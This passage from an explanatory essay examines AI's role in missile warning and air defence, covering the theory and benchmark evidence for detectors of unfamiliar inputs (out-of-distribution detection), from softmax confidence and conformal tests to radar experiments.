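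The second explanation seems more likely. Reading a list of goods and looking things up is everyday work for a chatbot, and CNN's reporters describe the failure as a hallucination, the usual term for output that a model makes up. Nothing they report suggests that the manifest was strange in the way the moon was strange to the Thule radar. It is also harder to say which inputs fall outside a chatbot's competence. A gun detector has one job, and engineers can compare a new picture with the pictures it was trained on. People use a chatbot for almost anything, so there is no short list of intended inputs to compare a manifest with.

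How the report was passed on mattered as much as the error in it. In June 1980, American officers could see that the missile counts were wrong because they had the direct sensor feeds. The officers who planned the boarding had a finished report in a familiar format, two stages removed from the doubtful step. They found the mistake by going back to the underlying material, which the format had made seem unnecessary. CNN's sources said there was no single standard for verifying what such tools produce, and that similar hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies.

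### What AI does in missile warning and air defence

Very little is public about trained models in missile warning. Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026), an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes the American systems now in service as "semi-automated". Computers detect and track possible launches, as they have for decades, and human operators interpret the results.

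By 2024, Northrop Grumman, an American defence company, was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce the number of false missile tracks. The software uses features such as an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. Agahi does not say whether the software has entered service. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which adapts commercial technology for military use, has announced plans to develop technology that combines satellite, radar and other intelligence and finds connections that analysts might miss.

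Other functions remain proposals. One is for AI to compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of past launches, but computers already did this in 1980, so AI would at most do it better. Another is for it to look for unusual patterns in sensor readings that suggest a fault, in effect acting as an OOD detector for the equipment. Agahi argues that this would be especially useful because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. But software that checked only sensor readings would have missed both the training tape of 1979 and the faulty chip of 1980.

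The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from September 2026, describes a broader role for AI. In it, Isabelle Williams writes that AI already supports intelligence analysis, targeting and decision-making in ways that could affect how leaders interpret a warning, even where the warning system itself uses no AI. She names no particular system, but the ship is a fair example of what she describes.

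Classifiers that separate drones from birds exist, but the published accounts of the Polish and Lithuanian air defence alarms caused by birds do not show whether a trained model was involved.

### Whether AI will reduce false alarms

People who expect AI to reduce false alarms point to the volume of data. Agahi writes that satellites, radars and other sources produce more than analysts can absorb in a crisis, and that AI could combine it quickly enough for operators to rule out false alarms and concentrate on credible threats. But she cautions that deciding whether a detected launch is a real threat takes political and military context that the AI may lack. Petrov used this kind of context when he argued that nobody starts a war with five missiles.

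Williams is more worried about losing the ability to anticipate failures. Past safety reviews of nuclear systems assumed that the systems behave largely as designed, that engineers can test them adequately and that human judgement stays central. She argues that with AI these assumptions "may no longer be valid", partly because AI works across many connected systems rather than being a separate piece of hardware that someone can inspect. She wants governments to carry out new independent reviews that take AI into account.

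Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that better accuracy would not be enough. In their hypothetical exercise, an AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official takes this as a possible sign of preparation. They also cite a survey experiment that asked nearly 3,000 Americans about ending an imagined war with Iran by a nuclear strike. Support was 31.6 per cent among people who read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6 per cent among those who read that it would kill 2 million, a small difference even though participants had accurate figures. The experiment involved no AI and no warning of an attack, so it supports the general point about human judgement more than any claim about detectors.

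The optimists, who count false alarms, and the pessimists, who ask whether people will understand the ones that remain, could both be right. A trained filter might remove most false tracks and still raise a false alarm on a rare input for reasons nobody can reconstruct. Operators used to few alarms might then take that one more seriously than their predecessors would have.

Combining data sources helps more when their errors are independent. If a satellite mistakes sunlit clouds for a threat, a radar that detects nothing can correct the error. But the solar burst of 1967 disturbed several radar sites at once, and software that counted agreement between radars as confirmation would have assigned higher confidence to the wrong answer. Combining sources can also create a false report, as happened with the chatbot in the ship case, though a chatbot reading documents is weak evidence about software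 that compares missile tracks.

A filter that removes false tracks can also remove real ones. Software trained on ordinary ballistic missiles might reject a weapon that glides and turns at lower altitude, because its speed and height wouldn't match theirs. The Space Force could measure both kinds of error by running the old and new software on the same recorded data, including past false alarms and test launches of unusual weapons, but it has published no such comparison.

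## What theory says about recognising an input nobody specified

Tests on recorded data don't cover entirely new inputs, so engineers have to study a detector's method to judge how it would treat them.

*Combine and Conquer* (Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues, 2024) describes out-of-distribution detection as a statistical hypothesis test. The test starts by assuming that an input comes from the same distribution as the training data, meaning that the same process produced both. The detector rejects this assumption if the input's score is too extreme. The detector has no description of the alternative, because nobody has representative examples of future unfamiliar inputs. Most scores use the classifier's confidence, the input's distance from the training examples or its estimated probability density.

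### Low confidence

A classifier computes a number f_k(x) for each class k, and softmax turns these numbers into probabilities:

p(k | x) = exp(f_k(x)) / Σ_r exp(f_r(x))

The simplest score for recognising an unfamiliar input is the largest probability the model assigns to any class. If a model gives "missile" a probability of 0.55 and "aircraft" 0.45, the score is 0.55, and a detector that requires at least 0.9 flags the input as unfamiliar.

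Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that this score can fail far from the data. Their theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and every f_k changes linearly within each region. Multiplying an input by larger and larger factors eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. The class scores in that region change at different rates, so the gap between the highest score and the others grows without limit and the confidence approaches 100 per cent.

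If the difference between the scores for two classes grows by 0.1 for each unit of signal strength, the confidence is 73 per cent at 10 units, 99.3 per cent at 50 and more than 99.99 per cent at 100. A detector trained on signals of up to 10 units would therefore classify a signal of 100 units with almost 100 per cent confidence, even though it is far stronger than any signal in the training data.

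Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to bounded inputs such as images, and real sensors have a maximum reading. Some classifiers also don't have the flaw. In a radial basis function network, the class scores depend on the distance to stored training examples, so an input far from all of them gets nearly equal probabilities for every class. Hein and colleagues also trained ordinary networks to be unsure about images of random noise. This lowered their confidence on noise and on some unrelated real images, but it doesn't guarantee low confidence on an input that resembles neither.

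A classifier can also have low confidence in a familiar input because it fits two known classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of photographs that show objects from both. High confidence in an unfamiliar input is a more dangerous error. A model trained to separate cars from trucks may confidently label a dog as a truck if the dog shares the features that distinguish trucks from cars.

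### Distance from the training examples

Before its last step, a network reduces each input to a list of numbers called features, written e(x). A detector can measure how far these are from the features of the training examples. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which has the square

D²(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

where μ_c is the average feature list for class c and Σ, the covariance matrix, describes how much the features normally vary, separately and together. The formula measures each departure against normal variation. If a feature typically varies by 1 unit, a departure of 5 units adds 25 to the total, but if it typically varies by 10 units, the same departure adds only 0.25.

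A distance measure can separate two kinds of input only if the network's features differ between them, and those features depend on what the network was trained to do. Li and colleagues trained a network on aircraft, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, because nothing in the training had required the network to tell the two apart.

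Even when one feature reveals an unfamiliar input, variation in the others can hide it. Suppose the features vary independently in bell curves, and an unfamiliar input differs by five standard deviations in one of them. A detector that uses only that feature, and is set to flag 5 per cent of familiar inputs, catches 99.9 per cent of such cases. With 512 features, ordinary variation in the other 511 hides most of the difference, and the detector catches only about one in five.

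To discard the irrelevant features, engineers would need to know which unfamiliar inputs to expect. Li and colleagues found that using unfamiliar images to choose features greatly improved detection of those images but made detection of other kinds worse.

### Low density

A third approach estimates p(x), the probability density of the familiar data, and flags inputs where it is low. This seems the most natural way to define "unusual", but density depends on the units of measurement. If someone re-expresses a measurement x as f(x), the new density is

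p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

where f′ is the rate at which f changes. Stretching part of the scale spreads the same inputs more thinly and lowers their density.

Radar noise is a simple example. Measured as a multiple of its average, noise power has a density of roughly e⁻ˣ. A reading at a hundredth of the average has a density of 0.99 and an average reading has 0.37, so the faint one looks more ordinary. In decibels, the logarithmic scale that radar engineers often use, the faint reading has a density of 0.002 and the average one 0.085, so the average one looks more ordinary.

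Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, proved that this problem is general. Under mild conditions, any ranking of densities can be produced by re-expressing the data in a reversible way. This is true even for a perfect density model, so more data and better training would not help. Engineers rarely choose a representation with anomaly detection in mind, and Le Lan and Dinh see no reason to expect the default one to match people's idea of what is abnormal.

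One remedy is to divide p(x) by a second density that describes where unfamiliar inputs are likely to be. The factor |f′(x)| then cancels, so the ranking no longer depends on the units. However, choosing the second density requires guessing what the unfamiliar inputs look like.

A detector can catch more unfamiliar inputs if its designer correctly guesses how they will differ from familiar ones. Li and colleagues consider familiar readings that cluster around 0 and unfamiliar ones around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector with a perfect model of the familiar readings flags values far from 0 on either side. If it flags 5 per cent of familiar readings, it catches 52 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. A detector that flags only high values catches 64 per cent while flagging the same share of familiar readings, but its designer must know in advance that the unfamiliar readings are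 high.

### Whether detectors measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues conclude that detecting unfamiliar inputs with a classifier trained only on familiar ones is misconceived. Such a detector can measure whether the classifier is uncertain or whether its features are unusual, but neither is the same as the input coming from a different distribution. They argue that adjusting the score cannot fix this.

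They also reject several popular fixes. One is to train many models and treat disagreement among them as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. But the models converge as they train on more familiar data, so the disagreement fades even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. Another is to add an "other" class, which in their experiment worked only for test objects similar to its examples. Larger models trained on more data did better, but even the largest had features that failed to separate some unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

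The argument shows that these detectors have no general guarantee, though Li and colleagues accept that they sometimes do reasonably well on standard tests. On the more recent test set in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), however, every detector built on an ordinary trained classifier accepted most of the unfamiliar images when set to accept 95 per cent of the familiar ones.

Balachandran (2026) describes the findings in *Decodable but Not Detectable* as complementary to this argument rather than a rebuttal of it. In 19 test settings, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples of the unfamiliar inputs usually identified them well. No detector trained only on familiar inputs did as well. The network contained information that distinguished the unfamiliar inputs, but the detectors had no examples showing where to find it.

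Balachandran also describes an error that matters for recorded military data. His test used office memos as the unfamiliar class but left them among the documents that defined "familiar". The detector rated a random memo as stranger than a random familiar document only 33 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. When he removed the memos and retrained the model, the figure rose to 91 per cent. The Swedish navy's mislabelled herring recordings carried the same risk.

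Even a perfect test for whether an input comes from outside the training distribution would not fully meet a warning system's needs. It would miss a moonrise like those in the training recordings, even if the written requirements omit the moon. It would also flag a new type of missile, which the system must still report.

### What no detector can learn

Learning theorists have asked whether any algorithm could learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) call detection learnable if some algorithm approaches the lowest achievable error as it receives more familiar examples. The same algorithm must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration. They prove that detection is not learnable if every combination is allowed, because familiar and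 unfamiliar inputs may overlap.

Suppose, for example, that a radar receives only two kinds of echo, A and B. Familiar objects produce each half the time, and unfamiliar objects always produce B. If 10 per cent of the objects are unfamiliar, a detector that accepts B as familiar is wrong 10 per cent of the time, while one that flags it as unfamiliar is wrong 45 per cent of the time. If 90 per cent are unfamiliar, accepting B is wrong 90 per cent of the time and flagging it only 5 per cent. The training data contain only familiar objects, so they look the same in both situations and no algorithm can use them to choose the right rule.

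Fang and colleagues also prove that detection can be unlearnable when the two groups don't overlap. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that this holds even when the algorithm may use any rule and the number of examples isn't limited in advance. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and an input that falls into one might be a familiar kind that hasn't turned up yet or something foreign.

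They also found conditions under which detection works. If unfamiliar inputs always lie more than some known distance τ from every familiar one, a detector that accepts only inputs within τ of a training example will never accept an unfamiliar one. It will also wrongly flag fewer familiar inputs as training examples accumulate. This may help explain why real detectors do better than the negative theorems suggest, since the unfamiliar images in many test sets are clearly different from the familiar ones.

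This condition is hard for a warning system to meet. Someone has to know τ, which means already knowing something about inputs nobody has seen. The examples must also cover the familiar region densely. If ten evenly spaced values are enough to cover one measurement, two measurements need 100 combinations and ten measurements need 10 billion, although real data usually fill only a small part of that space.

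Whether two groups overlap depends partly on the sensor. Because the Thule radar's pulses were identical, it could show the moon at the same range as a missile, so no score computed from range alone could have separated them. RCA's engineers solved the problem by changing the measurement.

### A guarantee about familiar inputs

There is one guarantee that requires no knowledge of how the score works. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a procedure that compares a new input's score with the scores of n familiar inputs that engineers have kept out of training. If higher scores mean stranger inputs, the conformal p-value is

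p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1)

Suppose the engineers set aside 999 recordings of ordinary inputs. A new input arrives, and four of the 999 score at least as high as it does. The new input's p-value is (1 + 4) / 1,000, or 0.005. If the system flags everything with a p-value of 0.01 or less, it flags this input.

If the new input is ordinary, like the other 999, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000. The system flags an input only if its score is in the top ten, so an ordinary input has a 1 per cent chance of being flagged. This holds however the scores are distributed and however the network produced them. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) gives upper and lower limits on the false-flag rate, and both are exactly 1 per cent with 999 scores, a threshold of 0.01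 and no ties.

The number of calibration scores limits how strict the test can be. With 999 scores, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so a system that may flag only one familiar input in 10,000 would never flag anything. The main radars of the DEW Line were allowed about 6 false alarms per 10 million decisions. A conformal test that strict needs about 1.7 million calibration scores, which is a full day's decisions from one radar.

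The 1 per cent is also an average over all the calibration sets that the engineers might have collected. With the one set they have, of 999 scores, the detector's true false-flag rate will usually be between 0.5 and 1.6 per cent. Bates and colleagues offer a stricter guarantee that holds for most individual calibration sets, but it can make the detector less likely to catch unfamiliar inputs.

A more practical weakness is that the calibration inputs must come from the same conditions as the inputs in service. Hodge and colleagues describe a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night, when the same objects produce different images. A radar calibrated in January would flag far more than 1 per cent of ordinary echoes once the spring migration began.

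Most importantly, the guarantee covers only familiar inputs. A detector that scored inputs at random would satisfy it, yet would flag echoes from the moon no more often than ordinary echoes, 1 per cent of the time. In *Beyond Validity*, Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) stress that knowing what is normal does not show how well a score will separate it from future anomalies. Engineers can check in advance whether they have enough calibration data for detection to be possible, but not whether it will succeed.

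Rare anomalies are harder to catch when a system tests inputs in batches and limits the expected share of false flags among all its flags. Hennhöfer and Preisach work through a case with 1,000 calibration scores, 1,000 new inputs and a limit of 10 per cent. The standard procedure cannot flag anything unless at least ten inputs have very small p-values. Even with a perfect score, it catches all the anomalies if the batch contains ten, but only about 3 per cent of them on average if it contains five.

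Conformal p-values make different scores comparable. Dadalto and colleagues convert several scores into p-values in a similar way and combine them, so that one score can detect what another misses. They have to correct for correlation, because scores computed from the same input tend to be correlated. The combination still cannot detect a difference that none of the scores measures.

### Testing an input against physics

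An engineer who knows how a threat must behave can test for that directly. Once a missile's engines have stopped and it is above the air, gravity alone determines its path. Six numbers, three for position and three for velocity at one moment, fix the whole path. A computer can search for the six that best match the radar's measurements by minimising

χ² = Σ [(measured value − predicted value) / σ]²

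where σ is the typical error of each measurement. If even the best path leaves a large χ², the object is not in free flight.

Five detections that each give a range and two angles provide 15 measurements. The computer chooses six numbers to fit a path to them, which leaves nine independent checks. For a real missile, χ² should be around 9 and will exceed 21.7 only 1 per cent of the time if the engineers have described the measurement errors correctly. Two detections provide only six measurements, which some path will usually fit almost exactly, so the test needs a longer track or extra information such as Doppler speed.

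Like a conformal test, the physical test limits an error rate. The conformal test limits how often the system flags inputs like those in its recordings, while the physical test limits how often it rejects a genuine ballistic missile, including a type that nobody has launched before. This is a large advantage in missile warning, where there are barely any recordings of real attacks.

The test checks only whether an object's motion fits a model of ballistic flight. Satellites and falling rocket bodies also move under gravity, so the object behind the 1979 Mount Hebo alarm could have passed. A gliding weapon would fail, although it is a threat. A poor fit therefore means only that the object is not a ballistic missile, and a system that treated every poor fit as harmless would miss real threats.

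### The moon, a cloud and a flock

The table gives the likely result of applying each approach to three of the historical inputs. These results are reasoned expectations, because nobody has built the detectors or tested them on these events.

| Input | Score learned from recordings | Fit to a physical model of the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Moon echo, 1960 | Catches it if the features capture its slow motion and the recordings contain no moonrise | Catches it |
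| Cloud reflection, 1983 | May catch it if it is brighter than anything recorded | Probably catches it after about a minute |
| Flock of birds | Usually misses it | Rules out a missile, but not a drone |

The physical model works best in the case of the moon. In the earlier example, the radar showed the moon at a range of 1,332 kilometres, which in the lower beam corresponds to a height of about 217 kilometres above the ground. An object at that height with almost no speed would fall to Earth in less than four minutes, but the moon took at least 20 minutes to climb from one beam to the other.

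A learned score might miss the moon's echo, because its apparent range was ordinary and a very strong echo could make a ReLU network more confident instead of less. Distance in feature space would flag the echo only if the network had learned to represent speed or the number of returns. If the training recordings included moonrises, the echo would not count as unfamiliar, but that would be harmless as long as somebody had labelled the moonrises correctly.

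The cloud reflection is harder for a physical model because the satellite sees a missile while its engines are still burning. The model has to allow for unknown thrust, so it can fit more things. Movement still helps to tell the two apart. A missile that accelerates at 20 metres per second squared travels 36 kilometres in its first minute, while a cloud in a wind of 30 metres a second moves less than two. If each pixel covers three kilometres, the missile crosses about 12 of them and the cloud moves by less than one. Forden's worry about a storm front applies here too, since sunlight reflecting off one cloud after another could look like a moving plume.

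Engineers could also model the harmless cause, using the positions of the sun and the satellite to predict when a reflection is possible. But they would have repeated the designers' mistake if their rule treated clouds as level mirrors. That rule would have predicted no reflection towards Cosmos 1382 on 26 September 1983, because a reflection in that direction required cloud surfaces tilted by at least 14 degrees. A learned score would not need the geometry, but the signal would have to look unusual, and sunlit clouds were common in the satellites' data.

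A flock of birds in level flight is easy to tell from a ballistic missile. It is harder to tell from a drone, which can also fly slowly, turn and change height, and the air-defence officers in Poland and Lithuania were looking for drones. A model broad enough to include every drone also fits most birds. Learned scores do no better, because birds and drones are both familiar and their echoes overlap.

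## Experiments on detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Theory rules out a detector that always works, but one that usually works would still be useful. Only experiments can show how often a given detector succeeds. Researchers can't collect examples of things that nobody has thought of, so instead they train a classifier on some kinds of object, show it other kinds, and measure how well a detector tells the two groups apart. Most of these experiments use photographs, which are plentiful and already labelled, but a few use radar.

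### How a benchmark works

The usual source of familiar inputs is ImageNet-1k, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses it in a common test for detectors. The test combines 45,000 ImageNet photographs that were not used to train the classifier with photographs from five other collections, whose subjects are meant to fall outside the 1,000 classes. The detector scores each photograph for strangeness.

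The "near" collections are SSB-hard and NINCO, and the "far" collections are iNaturalist (plants), Textures (surfaces and patterns) and OpenImage-O (a general assortment). ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that it is hard to say what counts as near, so Zhang and colleagues grouped the collections by how badly existing detectors had done on them. Near inputs for ImageNet are therefore harder partly by definition. For the smaller benchmarks, they grouped collections by content. For a classifier of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, "near" means photographs of other objects, and "far" includes handwritten digits, house numbers and scenery.

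The most common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher strangeness score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50 per cent and perfect separation gives 100 per cent. When Li and colleagues tested their network, trained on aircraft, cats and trucks, on images of dogs, a distance-based detector scored 53.7 per cent.

AUROC summarises performance across every possible threshold, but a deployed system has to use one. Researchers therefore also set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95 per cent of familiar inputs, and report the miss rate, which is the share of unfamiliar inputs it accepts. Papers call this FPR@95, but some use that name for a different quantity. Zhang and colleagues treat unfamiliar inputs as the ones to find, so their FPR@95 is the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95 per cent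 of unfamiliar ones.

A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many unfamiliar inputs. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves of equal width, and the threshold flags one familiar input in 20, an AUROC of 90 corresponds to a miss rate of 43 per cent, 95 to 25 per cent, and 99 to 5 per cent. That threshold is very loose for a warning system. A DEW Line radar made 1.7 million decisions a day, so it would have raised 85,000 flags daily. At the line's own limit of about 6 false alarms in 10 million decisions, the detector with an AUROC of 99 would miss 94 per cent of unfamiliar inputs. Flags that only prompt another automatic check can be much more frequent than alarms, but the usual scores are a poor guide to performance at strict thresholds.

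### Results for far and near inputs

The best ImageNet result that Zhang and colleagues reported in 2023 was an AUROC of 96.05 for far inputs and 82.16 for near ones. Under the bell-curve assumption, those scores correspond to miss rates of about 20 and 63 per cent. Both scores came from combining a detector called ASH with a network trained on randomly altered pictures. No detector was best on every benchmark.

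Miss rates have since fallen, partly because the networks have improved. In many networks, the feature list for some images consists of small numbers, and the ordinary distance measure then rates those images as familiar whatever they show. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) removed this effect by scaling every feature list to the same magnitude. This small change lowered the miss rate by an average of 7.6 percentage points across 44 image models, and the best model missed 17.7 per cent of unfamiliar images across the five collections.

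*Fi-ImageNet-1k*, from September 2026, tested 21 detectors on the model EVA02-L and reported the miss rate of the best one for each collection. The table compares those miss rates with the results of the scaled distance measure on a smaller model, ConvNeXtV2-B.

| Unfamiliar images | Group | *Mahalanobis++*, ConvNeXtV2-B | *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, best of 21 on EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | Far | 1.3% | 1.2% |
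| OpenImage-O | Far | 7.8% | 5.8% |
| Textures | Far | 26.5% | 21.2% |
| NINCO | Near | 22.4% | 16.9% |
| SSB-hard | Near | 46.9% | 33.1% |

The right-hand column somewhat overstates how well a detector would do in practice, because the researchers could pick the best one after seeing the results, while an engineer has to choose beforehand. Some collections also contain a few pictures of known classes, and a detector loses points for correctly accepting them. Every image in NINCO was checked to avoid this. Even so, the best detectors now miss hardly any plants but about a third of the images in SSB-hard.

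The contrast is larger when the far inputs are very different from the familiar ones. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) used a model that matches pictures with written labels. With CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, as the familiar inputs, the model's AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs was 99.97 on handwritten digits and 84.19 on CIFAR-10, a similar set of photographs with other classes.

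A detector that works well on one network can be useless on another. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested ASH, which produced the 2023 record, on a network called Swin-T and found an average AUROC of 45, which is worse than guessing. *Sparsity as a Key* (2026) reached 76.76 for near inputs and 92.21 for far ones on the same network. Both scores are below the 2023 record, although Swin-T classifies ordinary ImageNet pictures more accurately than the network used for that record.

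The choice of detector matters less with large pretrained models. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) compared a simple distance measure with a more elaborate method in 59 pairings of model and task. Either method could do better with small models, but the two did almost equally well with the largest. The elaborate method reached an AUROC of 94.3 at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, without class labels or retraining of the large model.

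That is a strong result on a hard pair, but the inputs were "unfamiliar" only in a weaker sense. The large model, DINOv3, had already learned from well over a billion images, which almost certainly included cars, ships and most other things in CIFAR-10. Those objects were absent only from the examples used to calibrate the detector. A warning system could benefit in the same way from a model trained on many kinds of radar data, if such data were available.

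Detectors can also make the opposite mistake and flag familiar objects in new conditions as unfamiliar. Zhang and colleagues added blurred, restyled and newly collected pictures of the 1,000 known classes to the familiar set. The near AUROC of most detectors fell by more than 10 points because they flagged these pictures as unfamiliar. The best near AUROC was 69.66. A radar detector could likewise send operators flags about ordinary aircraft they know well when rain or a worn component alters the echo.

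### Who chose the unfamiliar inputs

Researchers chose every unfamiliar collection in these benchmarks, so somebody had foreseen each kind of image. This matters even more when engineers use unfamiliar examples to adjust the detector. As a precaution, they usually adjust it on half of a collection and test it on the other. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, point out that this split can reveal that a detector has memorised individual images, but not that it has learned to recognise the collection.

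With ImageNet as the familiar data, a simple linear detector had an AUROC of 98.9 when it was trained on half of each test collection, and 91.7 when it was trained only on the other collections. With CIFAR-100, the figures were 94.5 and 74.7. A score that used no unfamiliar examples reached 89.1 on ImageNet and 80.8 on CIFAR-100. Most of the detector's apparent gain over this score on ImageNet therefore came from training on the test collections. On CIFAR-100, training on unfamiliar examples made it worse than the score at recognising new kinds of input.

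Adding more collections reduced the problem but did not remove it. Engineers can still use unfamiliar data for small adjustments, since Lee and Kang found no such effect when they tuned a single number on a separate validation collection.

Suppose engineers train a missile-warning system's detector of unfamiliar inputs on recordings of moonrises, satellites and solar noise, all labelled as unfamiliar. It may do very well on other moonrises but miss inputs with a cause that was not in its training data. A fairer test would leave one cause out of training completely, for example by training on satellites and solar noise and testing on moonrises. Even this test can use only causes that somebody already knows about.

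*Fi-ImageNet-1k* comes closer to unforeseen inputs by using pictures that ImageNet's creators included by mistake and that show none of its 1,000 classes. An earlier project had relabelled all 50,000 validation images and could not assign 2,597 of them to a class. Annotators examined these again and identified 655 as something specific outside those classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, originally labelled as an electric ray. At least two annotators had to agree on each picture, and they left out 980 that they could not settle.

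The best of the 21 detectors missed 65.0 per cent of these 655 images, nearly four times its best miss rate on NINCO. The sampling error is under four percentage points, too small to explain the gap.

Unforeseen inputs may not always be this hard to recognise. These pictures entered the collection because people took them for a known class, so the collection favours lookalikes. False alarms involve a similar selection, since the harmless things that cause them resemble a missile in some way. The 65 per cent is therefore probably a better guide to the difficulty of the problem than the 1.2 per cent for plants, although neither figure can be applied to a radar.

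### Radar experiments

Radar experiments are fewer and much smaller. In *Reconstruction-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Short-Range FMCW Radar*, Kahya, Yavuz and Steinbach (2023) mounted a small 60-gigahertz radar two metres up in ten rooms in homes and offices. The familiar input was a person walking one to five metres away. The unfamiliar inputs were a table fan, a toy car, two kinds of vacuum cleaner, and swinging laundry, blinds, plants and a paper bag.

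The detector was an autoencoder, a network that compresses each radar image into a short code and tries to rebuild the image from it. The researchers trained it only on walking people, using 20,000 images from six rooms, so other moving objects should produce unusual codes or poor reconstructions. They tested it on 10,000 images of walking people and 12,000 of other objects from the remaining four rooms. Separate rooms were essential because, as they note, such networks tend to learn the room itself. The detector's AUROC was 90.72, compared with 89.86 for the best competing method.

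The 12,000 unfamiliar images are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The radar records 20 images a second, so they amount to about ten minutes of data, and they cover only eight kinds of object. The same four people walked in both the training and test recordings, so the experiment does not show how often the detector would flag a stranger with an unusual walk. It does provide fairly good evidence that the detector can cope with a new room.

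A later radar experiment used strangers' faces as the unfamiliar inputs. Kahya, Sivrikaya and colleagues (2025), in *FARE*, trained a network to recognise the faces of five people sitting 25 centimetres from a radar, then tested it on 27,428 radar images of those faces and 22,458 images of 11 strangers' faces. The AUROC was 96.91, but the detector missed 19.5 per cent of the images of strangers.

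The same experiment shows the risk of borrowing methods from photography. The researchers applied ten existing detectors to an ordinary network trained on the same radar data, and many scored below 50. For two of the five known people, one detector scored 0.0, meaning it rated practically every stranger as more familiar than the known person. Reversing its scores would have produced an almost perfect detector, but engineers with no recordings of strangers could not have known to reverse them.

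Both experiments took place indoors, within a few metres of the radar. Air-defence radars are used to detect much more distant objects, and the research closest to that use concerns micro-Doppler, the pattern of frequency shifts that moving parts such as rotor blades add to an echo. Kahya and colleagues' 2023 paper mentions a comparison of detectors on simulated micro-Doppler signals. Simulation makes it easy to leave one kind of target out of the training data and test whether a detector flags it. But simulated echoes, like any invented training data, lack anything the programmer forgot to include.

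Researchers working with radar images of the ground often use MSTAR, an American collection from the 1990s of military vehicles such as tanks and lorries. They train a classifier on some of the vehicle types and treat the rest as unknown, a task known as open-set recognition. This is a useful test of whether a system would notice a new kind of tank, but a poor test of how it would handle unfamiliar harmless objects, because the unknown objects are military vehicles too. Another problem is that each type of vehicle mostly stood on its own patch of ground, so a network can learn to recognise the ground, much as Lee and Kang's detectors learned to recognise a collection.

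A classifier that separates birds from drones could take similar shortcuts. If its makers record gulls on a beach in spring and their own quadcopters over an airfield in summer, the network may learn the difference between the two places. A convincing test would record birds and drones at a site and in a season that were absent from training. Testing whether the network recognises unfamiliar inputs would also require a bird species and a drone model that were absent from training. The two tests should have separate scores, because a system that flags a familiar species only because the hill behind it is unfamiliar has made a mistake.

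### A proposed signal that added nothing

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards, for example when landing a simulated spacecraft. Its actions affect what it senses next, so a detector has to judge a sequence of events. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026), Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew tested a new signal for such detectors.

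The researchers trained one network to predict the next state from the present state and the agent's action, and another to predict the present state from the next one. In normal operation, the difference in accuracy between the two networks should follow a regular pattern. The researchers expected a fault to disturb that pattern. They also hoped that comparing the networks would cancel out errors on events that are hard to predict in either direction.

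One study tested 15 detectors in six simulated environments, with ten separately trained agents in each. The main comparison used four kinds of fault: noisy sensors, missing readings, a sudden shift in all the readings and a stuck control. A new detector ranked first with an average AUROC of 95.8, compared with 91.7 for the best existing method.

But a version without the backward network did just as well. Its AUROC was 0.2 points higher, which was not statistically significant, and it raised the alarm about two steps sooner. The advantage over older detectors came from other parts of the design. Averaging the score over 20 steps added 4.0 points in one set of tests, and taking the agent's action into account added 1.0. Mittag and colleagues recommend the simpler version and say that without this comparison they would have wrongly credited the backward network.

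They also found that many detectors can appear to work when there is nothing to detect. A detector's score often drifts upwards during a run, even in normal operation, so comparing scores before and after a fault can mistake drift for detection. When Mittag and colleagues marked an imaginary fault in fault-free runs, eight of the 15 detectors appeared to detect it. In the main tests, they avoided this error by comparing each faulty run with a matching fault-free run at the same moment. In an earlier benchmark, this correction had cut one detector's AUROC from 90 to 54. Tests of radar detectors need the same precaution, because otherwise a detector that responds only to nightfall will be credited with detecting whatever happened that night.

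One fault was especially hard to detect because it replaced each observation with one from a few steps earlier, so every reading looked normal by itself. In the lunar lander environment, several detectors scored about 50 on this fault, and the new detector scored only about 68. Some wrongly modelled inputs are probably hard to detect for the same reason.

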